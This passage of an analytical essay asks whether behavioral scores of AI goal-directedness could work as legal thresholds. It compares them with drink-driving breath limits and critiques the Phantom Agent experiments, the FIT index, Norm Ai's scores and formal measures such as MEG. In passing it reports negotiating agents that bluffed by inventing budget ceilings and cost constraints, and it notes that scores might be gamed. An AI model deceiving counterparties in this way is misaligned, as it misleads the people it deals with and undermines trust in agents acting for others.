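# Are behavioral measures of goal-directedness ready to serve as legal thresholds?

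## What a legal threshold requires of a measurement

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that plans and carries out a series of actions on someone's behalf without a person directing each step. Agents schedule meetings, order groceries, and write and run code. Most recent ones combine a large language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model memory and tools and runs it in repeated steps. Researchers have proposed scores for how strongly such systems pursue goals. A legislature could use such a score as a legal threshold, for instance by requiring outside testing of every system that scores above a certain value.

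*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent" in the research literature. The leading companies also define it differently. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that language models direct their own processes and choice of tools. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposed that an agent must, at minimum, change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue objectives by planning over several steps, and keep track of the state of its surroundings between interactions. Bent was partly concerned about law, because policy writers had already begun to cite definitions that researchers had not agreed on.

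### Goal-directedness, capability and autonomy

A system's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action in each situation. A goal is an outcome that those actions might serve. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system's behavior is organized toward achieving a goal. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do when it fully uses its abilities, and from autonomy, which is how little human involvement it needs.

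Suppose a household calls a plumber about a leak. Capability is what the plumber could repair at their best, with full effort. Goal-directedness shows in what the plumber does when the first repair fails. One plumber tries another joint, fetches a part from the van and returns the next morning to check, while another with the same skills tightens a nut and leaves. Autonomy depends on whether the householder has to approve each step or can leave the plumber to work alone. A plumber's skill doesn't determine how persistent they are, and neither trait determines whether they work under supervision.

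Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier work tended to equate goal-directedness with task performance, which depends heavily on capability. Most of the models they tested could estimate the height of a toy block reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was the whole task. The same models did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, often because they stopped measuring too soon and so did not fully use the ability they had. Lassiter and Bent list autonomy and goal-directed behavior as separate dimensions, but they describe the latter as an ability to "form, understand, and achieve objectives". Achieving objectives takes capability, so a legal threshold that copied this phrase would partly measure skill. Interface proposes five levels based on supervision, with responsibility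 moving from the user to the developer as the user loses control. These levels don't measure goal-directedness either, since a system at the top level could still pursue its task weakly.

A behavioral measure is a score computed from a system's actions, without looking at its internal states. The investigator picks a candidate goal, lets the system act, and compares its actions with those that would serve the goal, often those of the best possible policy. For an internal measure, the investigator looks for signs of a goal or plan in the network's representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind both and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioral measures are attractive to regulators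 because an outsider who can run the system can compute them, even if the provider keeps the model's inner workings secret.

### Four legal uses of a score

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a chosen value, the cut-off, and entities above it face more scrutiny than those below. AI laws so far have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model as the quantity. The legal effect of exceeding the cut-off can vary widely. California's drink-driving law, for example, uses the percentage of alcohol in a driver's blood in four different ways.

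When a measurement serves as a bright line, crossing the threshold is enough to trigger the legal consequence. California's *Vehicle Code section 23152* makes it an offense to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more (0.08 grams per 100 milliliters of blood), and the prosecutor does not have to show that the driver was impaired. This use tolerates the least error, especially near the cut-off, because there is no later stage at which a court considers what the number stands for, such as impairment.

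The same section contains an older offense, driving "under the influence", for which the prosecutor must prove actual impairment, and here the reading only creates a presumption. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 23610*, a jury may infer impairment from a level of 0.08 or more, and a level below 0.05 supports the opposite presumption. The driver can respond with evidence such as a high tolerance for alcohol. A presumption may be wrong about some people as long as it is right about most and the exceptions have a practical way to prove that they are exceptions. The second condition was hard to meet in California. The California Supreme Court's *People v. McNeal* (2009) recounts that courts at first made drivers prove that their own ratio of breath to blood alcohol differed from the standard one, on the theory that each driver was best placed to know it. Some courts dropped the rule after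 experts testified that a person's ratio changes from hour to hour and is expensive to measure. An AI provider probably has better access to its own system than a driver has to their own ratio, which makes rebuttal more realistic.

A reading can also trigger closer review. Before an arrest, an officer may ask the driver to blow into a handheld device to decide whether there is reasonable cause to go further. A false alarm can mean an unpleasant trip to the station, but the driver takes another test there. A miss is harder to correct because the driver leaves without taking the second test. It therefore makes sense to set a trigger to catch too many cases rather than too few. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests that training computation may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter.

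Finally, the reading can be one piece of evidence among several. This use tolerates the most error, if whoever weighs the evidence knows how large the error may be. McNeal had driven through two red lights, slurred his speech and failed every sobriety test he tried, and his breath test showed 0.10 percent. The jury convicted him of driving under the influence but could not agree on the separate offense of driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more. The California Supreme Court inferred that nearly half the jurors had rejected the machine's result, yet all of them found him impaired based on the other evidence.

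### From legal needs to questions that can be checked

Validity and reliability matter for all of these uses. A measurement is valid if its score reflects the property it is said to measure, and reliable if repeated measurements of the same system agree. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

In writing on agents, "reliability" often refers instead to how consistently the agent itself performs over repeated attempts, and Lassiter and Bent use it that way. The two senses are hard to separate in practice because language-model agents can act differently each time they face the same task, so a score that varies may reflect a poor test or an erratic system. More runs reduce the noise. If a system completes a task half the time, 30 independent runs estimate its success rate to within about 18 percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence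 level, and 1,000 runs to within about 3. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) includes this uncertainty in the design of the rule, since a regulator sees only a finite sample of behavior.

Running a test more times does not make it more valid. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that regulators who rely on test scores assume the score is informative about the underlying quality. If the test has become so easy that it no longer separates systems, or if test items have leaked into training data, an approved system's abilities and risks may differ considerably from what its score suggests.

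The legal needs can then be put as questions that somebody could go and check:

- Standardization: does a written procedure fix everything that can move the score, including the tasks, the assumed goal, the instructions, the scaffold, the number of runs and the formula?
- Reproducibility: if two laboratories follow that procedure on the same system, do their scores agree closely enough to land on the same side of the cut-off?
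- Resistance to manipulation: how cheaply can the provider, or the system itself, move the score while leaving the underlying property as it was?
- Clear interpretation: can a judge or official without technical training explain what a given score means, how far off it may be, and what follows from it in law?

Failure on any of these causes practical problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that without agreement on how to measure a quantity, implementation may stall while the parties argue over details. It also cites a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance." The report also notes that a developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but evaluation results exist only once there is a model to evaluate. Duties about how to train a system therefore cannot easily depend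 on any behavioral measure of that system.

Some of these needs also conflict. A precise, computable rule is easier to reproduce, but it shows firms exactly where the legal line is. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) defines "boundary compliance" as the case where 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε, with θ the legal line, r the firm's position and ε a small margin. Firms that bunch just inside the line may have changed their conduct to get there, or a sharper measurement may have revealed that they were there all along. A regulator who sees only the scores cannot tell which. The choice of metric also matters. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* finds that providers who randomize can game some appealing requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group.

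### The drink-driving limit as a working threshold

Alcohol impairs driving by acting on the brain, which police can't sample at the roadside. A breath machine measures the alcohol in the last part of a deep exhalation, which has been in close contact with blood deep in the lungs. California treats the alcohol in 2,100 milliliters of breath as equal to the alcohol in 1 milliliter of blood. Scientists arrived at this ratio by comparing blood and breath samples taken from the same people at the same time, without needing to understand every reason the two might differ.

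Breath and blood alcohol measurements do diverge, and the California Supreme Court's *People v. Bransford* lists body temperature, atmospheric pressure, medical conditions and sex among the causes. In one group of experimental subjects, the true ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol ranged from 1,706 to 3,063. A displayed result of 0.08 would correspond to about 0.065 percent alcohol in the blood at the lowest ratio and 0.117 percent at the highest.

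The system's designers dealt with this by favoring the driver. The average ratio is closer to 2,300, but they chose 2,100 so that the machine would read low for most people. Breath machines also commonly drop the third decimal, so 0.099 becomes 0.09. A driver who distrusts the breath test can insist on a blood test. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Vangelder* (2013) cites studies in which the standard ratio overstated blood alcohol for between 0.3 and 2.3 percent of people.

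The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) approves the machines and published its first standard in 1973. According to NHTSA's *Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (2017), the agency has since 1993 tested each model at alcohol levels of 0, 0.020, 0.040, 0.080 and 0.160, and checked whether acetone affects its readings. NHTSA's *Model Specifications* sets separate requirements for screening devices, for evidential devices, whose results can serve as proof, and for the units that calibrate them. One handheld model on the screening list qualified as an evidential device only after its manufacturer improved the way it sampled breath. California once kept its own list but approved no new models after 1979. Police began to run out of working machines, and in 1985 the state adopted the federal list as an emergency measure.

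An individual breathalyzer may be inaccurate even if its model has been approved, so California's regulations require each machine to read within 0.01 of the true value, an eighth of the legal limit, and to be checked every 10 days or 150 uses. An officer must also watch the driver for 15 minutes before the test, because alcohol left in the mouth by a recent drink or regurgitation inflates the result.

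People differ in how impaired they are at 0.08, but the fixed number can still serve as a legal threshold because the legislature gradually changed what the prosecutor has to prove. The 1913 statute prohibited driving while "intoxicated". In 1969 a level of 0.10 created a presumption that the driver was under the influence, but drivers could still escape conviction by raising a doubt about their own condition. In 1981 the legislature made driving at 0.10 an offense in itself, and in 1989 it lowered the figure to 0.08. An amendment the next year defined the offense by breath as well as blood, so defendants could no longer contest the ratio used to convert one measurement to the other.

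Vangelder's case shows that a driver can measure over the limit even when his impairment is in doubt. A patrol officer clocked him at more than 125 miles per hour. He showed few signs of impairment in the roadside exercises, and his blood later tested at 0.087 and 0.088. At trial, an expert in lung physiology was prepared to testify that even a breath-testing machine in perfect working order does not measure what its makers suppose. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should not hear this testimony on the fixed-limit charge, because the legislature had already decided that approved models were good enough. Vangelder could still show that the particular machines had malfunctioned or that the police had calibrated or used them badly. His jury convicted him on the fixed-limit charge but could not agree on whether he was impaired, the reverse of what happened to McNeal.

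A rule this blunt needs to give fair warning. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), Justice Mosk wrote for the court that anyone who has drunk enough to approach the limit has reason to know they are at risk, and so rejected the complaint that drivers cannot know their own blood alcohol. An AI provider would need a comparable way to tell, before the regulator does, that a system is nearing the threshold.

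Whether an instrument works is a separate question from where to set a legal threshold. Sun (2026), in *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*, reported that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs wanted to cut the drink-driving limit from 80 to 30 milligrams per 100 milliliters of blood, or from 0.08 to 0.03 percent. The chemistry is the same at both levels, but the choice between them depends on how much risk a government will accept, which no measurement can settle.

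The comparison with AI is imperfect because the alcohol limit applies to a chemical quantity, and scientists could check breath readings against blood. California also has behavioral tests for drunkenness, the roadside exercises officers give drivers, but in these cases they were evidence for a jury to weigh and had no statutory cut-off. A behavioral score for goal-directedness would be a number, like a breath reading, but it would be based on observed conduct, and researchers have no agreed equivalent of the blood sample to check it against.

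## The case for judging AI systems by purposeful conduct

There is no physical test for goal-directedness or for human intent, so courts infer what people meant to do from what they did. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, extend this approach to AI systems. Daniel Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that makes AI agents for legal and compliance work. They argue that if persistence and adaptation count as signs of purpose in a person, they can also count in a machine. They don't claim that machines have minds, and they want the legal consequences to fall on the people and companies behind the system.

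### How courts infer intent

Contract law offers the easiest examples. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court judged the agreement by what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer, not by what he had privately meant. Two American laws, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, also recognize contracts that software makes with no human watching. On Gervais and Nay's reading of these laws, the decision to use the software supplies the intent.

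Criminal law requires more because a conviction carries blame. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, ranks mental states from purpose down through knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Prosecutors still have to prove these states mostly from circumstantial evidence. If a man tries a locked door, then a window, then comes back with a crowbar, most jurors will infer that he meant to get in. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge or intent to the company. In tort, the law of compensation for harm, a person who knows that an injury is substantially certain to follow from their act can be found to have intended it, even if they didn't want it.

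Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool. The law uses it to decide which promises bind, who deserves blame and which conduct needs closer control. The question about a machine is then whether treating its conduct as intentional would serve one of those ends in the case at hand, and the answer may be yes in tort and no in criminal law. They suggest that courts and regulators weigh five factors:

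- autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a person asked for and what the system did
- goal persistence through obstacles
- whether the design leads people to rely on the system
- opacity, meaning how hard it is for anyone, designers included, to reconstruct why the system acted as it did
- the setting, with a lower bar in fields such as healthcare and finance, or where children use the system

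Only goal persistence is squarely about goal-directedness. Autonomy is a separate property, and the last three factors concern the product and its users.

Other writers reason similarly. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, uses words like "want" in a purely behaviorist sense, in which an agent has a goal if its complex behavior tends to bring about a particular state of affairs. That is nearly the definition of goal-directedness. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats an agent's intention as the state of the world it plans toward, and proposes a higher standard for manufacturers whose agents cause harm intentionally than for those whose agents cause it accidentally. It concedes that intentions are harder to identify in systems trained by machine learning, where somebody has to infer them, than in older symbolic programs, which stored them explicitly.

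### Fifty server builds and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay wanted evidence that current agents behave in the ways courts look for. Their first experiment is a persistence test, a kind of test with a longer history in psychology and machine learning. An AI agent had one task, to build a small web server that answers requests from other programs and checks who is asking. While it worked, the test environment failed in four ways: software components went missing, files refused permission, something else occupied the network port, and the configuration became corrupted partway through. The experiment ran for fifty trials, and the order and severity of the failures varied at random. It produced five indices:

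- strategy diversity, the number of distinct approaches the agent tried in a trial
- recovery success rate, the percentage of trials that reached the original objective
- persistence index, the attempts the agent made before giving up, as a ratio of the opportunities it had
- obstacle acknowledgment, how often the agent referred to an earlier failure when it changed its plan
- goal drift rate, the percentage of trials in which it switched to a related but different objective

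The goal drift rate was zero. The agent never swapped the server for an easier or unrelated project, and when it stopped, it acknowledged the constraint that had stopped it. It almost never just repeated a failed command. Some trials counted as giving up still left behind complete code that would not run in the sabotaged environment. Gervais and Nay compare these trials to criminal attempts, where a person can have a purpose even when circumstances make success impossible.

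Oddly, the agent finished the task most often under the harshest condition, with all four failures active at once. Gervais and Nay attribute this to the agent dropping its failing tools altogether once small workarounds had become useless. For instance, it switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand.

The general picture is believable, since anyone who has watched a coding agent work has seen it try another route. But the experiment is weak as a measurement. Gervais and Nay report a figure only for goal drift, and fifty trials without drift can't rule out occasional drift. If the agent drifted in 6 percent of such tasks, a set of fifty would show no drift about one time in twenty. They don't report the completion rates or the number of trials at each level of severity, so the surprising result could be due to chance. They also don't name the model.

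The paper also describes no control system, although it calls the experiments controlled. This matters because zero drift is easy to achieve. An ordinary installation script that tries a list of fallbacks and stops when the list runs out would score zero in every trial, because it cannot adopt another goal. Its strategy diversity would probably be low, so a comparison could have shown which of the five indices separate an agent from a script. The failures in the experiments also obstructed the agent without giving it a competing goal to drift to.

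Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran both experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with minimal human steering. Gervais and Nay cite this as another example of how far a system's conduct can get from a person's initial instruction. An AI system therefore made the first judgment about whether an AI agent had kept to its goal. Gervais and Nay report no check of those judgments by people, and opposing counsel would probably challenge that first in court.

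In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software license. The buyer's agent had instructions to minimize cost, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's agent had instructions to maximize revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a negotiating playbook. All one hundred sessions ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted exchanges, and the final contracts contained terms that were not in the instructions. The agents also bluffed by opening with ambitious demands and inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints, though nothing in their prompts suggested these tactics.

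Gervais and Nay read the uniform agreement as a sign of structured strategy, but it could equally be a sign of weak purpose. A buyer who cares about the price walks away from some deals, and two agents that agree a hundred times out of a hundred may just be inclined to agree. Sessions in which the two mandates left no deal worth making would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The bluffing is the more useful finding for a court, because it shows companies what to expect from an agent they send to negotiate.

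### A test with numbers

A judge can weigh five factors without putting a number on any of them, but a regulator who wants a threshold needs a score. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose one. They work at CodeX, the Stanford legal informatics center that also published *The Phantom Agent*. Their Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) rates how far a system behaves like an intentional actor, on five dimensions that they take from law and philosophy. Each runs from 0 to 4:

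- Purpose (P) is about holding a stable goal. A purely reactive system gets 0, and one that keeps its goal through moderate distractions gets 3.
- Foresight (F) is about anticipating consequences, from none at all to reliable forecasts of several branching futures.
- Volition (V) is about starting things unprompted. A system that initiates simple subplans gets 2, and one that independently launches multi-step plans gets 3.
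- Temporal commitment (T) is about keeping a plan over time. Persisting for two or three steps earns 1, and holding up against deliberate disruption earns 4.
- Coherence (C) is about whether the system's steps, explanations and actions fit together.

Evaluators need no access to the model's internals. They would give the system planning problems and jobs that involve several tools, and then stress it with interruptions, distractions and attempts to redirect it. The overall score is a plain average:

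FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

The average determines which of five Intentionality Levels applies. Chiappetta and Mahari describe safeguards for lower, moderate and higher levels, not for each of the five, so the last column below matches their safeguards to their descriptions of the behavior at each level.

| FIT score | Level | Proposed safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.0 | 0 | Standard monitoring |
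| 1.0 to below 2.0 | 1 | Standard monitoring |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | 2 | Approval checkpoints, restricted tool use, structured logging |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | 3 | Mandatory human approval of high-impact actions, isolation from other systems, continuous checks for drift, incident procedures |
| 3.6 and above | 4 | As for level 3 |

These are recommendations to developers and deployers, and a legislature would have to turn them into legal duties. Chiappetta and Mahari advise keeping systems at a level that suits the setting, such as 1 or 2, and they call the cut-offs provisional. They don't explain why the top cut-off is 3.6, and they attach no separate safeguard to it.

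If raters give whole numbers, the score moves in steps of 0.2, and a score of 3.0 means 15 points out of 20. Chiappetta and Mahari's example, a hypothetical assistant that drafts commercial contracts, scores about 3.0. Suppose the log shows that such an assistant noticed a draft had no cap on liability, wrote one, and then adjusted the indemnity clause to match. One rater sees a simple subplan and gives the assistant 2 for volition and 3 on every other dimension. That makes 14 points, a score of 2.8 and level 2. A second rater sees a multi-step plan and gives 3 for volition as well, which makes 15 points, a score of 3.0 and level 3. Both readings of the entry are reasonable, but the second subjects the assistant to mandatory approvals and isolation.

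Systems with the same average can also differ widely. Of the 3,125 possible combinations of ratings, 121 add up to exactly 15 points, an average of 3.0. One is P4, F1, V4, T4, C2, a system that starts work on its own and sticks to its goal through deliberate disruption but foresees only trivial consequences. Another is P2, F4, V3, T2, C4, an excellent forecaster that holds a goal only over a short stretch. Chiappetta and Mahari would limit long-running work and self-started tool use for the first, and monitor the second more closely for strategic manipulation. They therefore want evaluators to report the five ratings along with the level. A law based only on the level would treat both systems the same.

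The second of those systems also shows that FIT measures more than goal-directedness. The foresight rating largely reflects capability, and the volition rating largely reflects autonomy. A provider could push a system's average over 3.0 by making it better at prediction without making it more persistent, which is the confusion of goal-directedness with capability that Everitt and colleagues criticized. A legislature that cared about goal pursuit could require minimum ratings for purpose and temporal commitment instead of relying on the average.

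Chiappetta and Mahari call FIT a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark, and nobody has yet built and tested it across domains. They say that the reliability of human scoring is unresolved, and that a system might display intentional structure during evaluation that it would not sustain in use. They also say that the index needs revision if independent evaluators following the same protocol can't reproduce comparable scores. The project's web page, Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, presents the test as a policy-ready tool for identifying systems intentional enough to trigger heightened scrutiny or liability, but an untested index can't yet fill that role.

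### Norm Ai's scores

Norm Ai has already scored real models for intentionality. *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* (Nay, 2026) reports that the average score for Anthropic's models has risen. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, averaged 7.39, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.48. Domain experts assigned the scores, considering autonomy, goal persistence, signals that invite reliance or assent, and how far the system's conduct departed from the initial prompt while still pursuing an intelligible objective. These criteria are closer to the factors in *The Phantom Agent* than to FIT.

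Nay doesn't state in the text what the maximum score is, how many experts took part, which tasks they judged or how much they disagreed. If the scale runs to 10, a small model from early 2024 already scored nearly three quarters of the maximum, which leaves little room for a cut-off that would separate today's powerful agents from older chatbots. Haiku was the smallest model in its family and Opus the largest in its own, so the rise reflects a difference in size as well as two years of progress. The upward trend is plausible, but nothing in the article justifies reporting the scores to two decimal places.

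Norm Ai has a financial interest in the idea, because it sells help with governing AI agents, and more companies will want that help if courts start to treat agents' conduct as legally consequential. *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had raised more than $260 million in under three years and ran an affiliated law firm, Norm Law, where AI agents do much of the work under senior attorneys. Norm Ai's *An effort toward bringing AI agents into the legal fold* announces a research lab on questions such as what "intention" means for AI in law. In it, Nay calls assurance and trust the key bottleneck to getting more benefit from AI agents.

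Its interests are mixed, because a law firm that relies on agents would have to answer for them under the same rules. Those interests are still a good reason to want someone else to repeat the scoring, but Nay's article doesn't give enough detail for anyone to do so.

### From one act to a whole system

Even if courts come to accept a machine's persistence as evidence of purpose, regulators may not be able to use it to classify systems in advance. The judges in *Lucy v. Zehmer* had a signed paper, a particular conversation and a buyer who had taken it seriously. Zehmer could offer another explanation, and the court could weigh it. A regulator who classifies a system before release has only a sample of test behavior, and has to predict from it how the system will act in settings nobody has chosen yet, with tools and instructions that customers will add later.

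Gervais and Nay don't ask for such a classification. They prefer factors to categorical rules, and one of their factors, the setting, isn't a property of the model. The same chatbot might count as acting intentionally in an app for children but not in an office tool. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also uses goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, along with predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. But it presents these as a framework for weighing evidence after a harm has occurred and tracing that harm to the developers, deployers or users responsible. Both proposals support using behavior as one piece of evidence among several, not as a bright-line test.

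Courts have not gone even that far. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, point out in their commentary *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the five factors are not yet elements of any recognized legal test. Gervais and Nay's main example from litigation is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. The court let several claims go forward on allegations about product design and foreseeability, which are ordinary grounds in such suits, and did not adopt a general doctrine of artificial intentionality.

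Classification in advance has one respectable precedent, which Gervais and Nay mention when they discuss animals. A keeper who knows that an animal has dangerous propensities is strictly liable for the harm it does, regardless of the animal's mental state. The animal's past behavior therefore changes the keeper's legal position before any further harm occurs. But only specific behavior counts. A dog's owner is put on notice if it bites a visitor, but not if it spends hours digging for a lost ball, even though the digging is very goal-directed. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a record of, for example, inventing budget ceilings in negotiations, rather than a high score for general purposefulness.

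Chiappetta and Mahari could answer that a general score gives earlier warning. They argue that systems with persistent goals and long plans can spread errors widely before anyone notices, so waiting for a record of specific harms takes too long. That would justify using high scores to trigger closer review if they predicted trouble. Nobody has shown that they do, and Chiappetta and Mahari list studies linking the score to accountability outcomes as future work.

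### Objective standards instead of machine intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law can mostly avoid asking whether AI systems have intentions. They assume that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, and they worry that companies could escape liability wherever the law requires an intention. They would therefore hold the people and organizations that design, train, host and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a program.

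Ayres and Balkin apply their argument to defamation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes, and it makes some up. If the victim is a public figure, American law requires "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would treat the model as a possibly defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing.

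The law goes easier on human speakers because fear of liability might silence them and deprive the public of something valuable. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to be as lenient with a program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. For copyright, they suggest a safe harbor that would let a company claim fair use if it takes a set of reasonable steps, such as filtering out near-copies of training material. Such a rule can be quite definite, and applying it doesn't require measuring how purposeful the model is.

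Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that systems without minds can't have intentions and that responsibility must always lead back to a human, but the two pairs agree on more than this suggests. Ayres and Balkin also say that the law should, where necessary, ascribe intentions to AI programs by presuming that they intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Gervais and Nay keep responsibility with humans and reject legal personhood for AI. The two pairs disagree about whether the degree of purposeful conduct should matter. Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers every program, however weakly it pursues anything, so applying it doesn't require a score for goal-directedness.

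California has already closed part of the liability gap without a behavioral threshold. Lee and colleagues describe AB 316, a 2025 statute that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil suit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the machine intended anything. Defendants can still contest causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

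Gervais and Nay's best reply rests on foreseeability. Under an objective standard, foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company would have expected, which in turn depends on how the system tends to behave. Recklessness, under the Model Penal Code, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that has seen its agent bluff in test negotiations can hardly claim that the next bluff was unforeseeable. If a company deliberately avoids stress tests, a court may treat that as equivalent to knowledge.

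Behavioral tests can therefore matter in court even to someone who thinks the idea of machine intention is confused. A detailed log of what the agent did, and under which conditions, is more useful there than a composite score of 3.0. The company would answer with its own records, and Lee and colleagues advise keeping those that show the agent's permissions, approval gates and configuration when it acted.

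## The case for measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

Two raters could read the same log and put a contract assistant on different sides of the FIT cut-off, because each has to judge what counts as a multi-step plan. A formula would remove that judgment, and several groups of computer scientists think they can define goal-directedness precisely enough to compute it. Most start from the idea that a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps an observer predict the system's behavior.

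### From Dennett's stance to a number

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance, which predicts behavior from what the system is made of and the laws of physics, works better for a falling stone. But a program that plays the board game Go is easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win. On this view, an observer may ascribe goals to a system whenever that improves prediction, so a regulator would not have to settle whether machines have minds.

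Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the two stances into competing hypotheses. A "device" reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and an "agent" picks actions that serve a goal. They gave each hypothesis an equal chance at the outset and applied Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over agents with different goals, and D is the same average over devices with different rules. In a test on a small grid with four colored balloons as possible goals, the method classified a system that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of about 940 to 1, and one that ran in circles as a device. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the difficulty of reaching the balloon made up for the roundabout route.

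Another system headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. It looked like an agent only if the observer allowed for agents that change goals. Otherwise, the device hypothesis fit its behavior better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions and call the probability subjective. Opposing experts in a court case could therefore start from different assumptions and reach different probabilities from the same log.

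*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. The method might count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because it is perfect for reducing the flow of water. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

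Kenton and colleagues' definition has odd results for finished products. An existing thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, they likewise consider the training process an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. This is awkward for a regulator, who has to classify the product. The definition also gives only a yes or no, not a score on which a regulator could set a cut-off.

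Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do produce a score. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random and compute a near-optimal policy for it, and the other is to draw the policy itself at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | drawn through a reward function) / P(π | drawn directly)

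Nobody can list every possible reward function, so the method trains a classifier on equal numbers of examples from the two processes. If the classifier assigns probability p to π having come from a reward function, then G = p / (1 − p). In 10,000 small random environments, the most informative feature was whether the policy chose to stay in place, and policies with high scores tended not to. A cut-off at the top of this scale would be fragile, since raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles G, from 49 to 99.

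Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on feedback about every word or word fragment in a solution to a math problem, and others on feedback about only one, chosen at random. A classifier could tell the copies apart, even when they had been trained on a different set of problems. But the classifier used the models' internal activations, so it was not a behavioral measure. Detecting how the copies had been trained also doesn't show that one pursues goals more strongly than another.

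### How MEG works

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the most fully worked out of these measures. Two of them had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and they wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Entropy measures randomness, so a fair coin has more of it than a loaded one.

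Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. It sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions and the outcome. The decision is the mouse's move, and the outcome is whether it gets the cheese. The utility function gives +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
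2. For each attainable level of success, build the most random policy that reaches it. An 80 percent success rate is an average utility of 0.6. A mouse could reach it by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60 percent of the time when it is on the right, but wanting cheese doesn't explain that preference for the left. The most random policy succeeds 80 percent of the time on both sides.
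3. Find the policy in this collection that best predicts the system. The measure of accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to whatever the system did. The 80 percent policy predicts this mouse best, with an accuracy of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the accuracy of random guessing. With two options that is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

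In general notation:

MEG = max over q in Q of E[ Σₜ ( ln q(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/nₜ) ) ]

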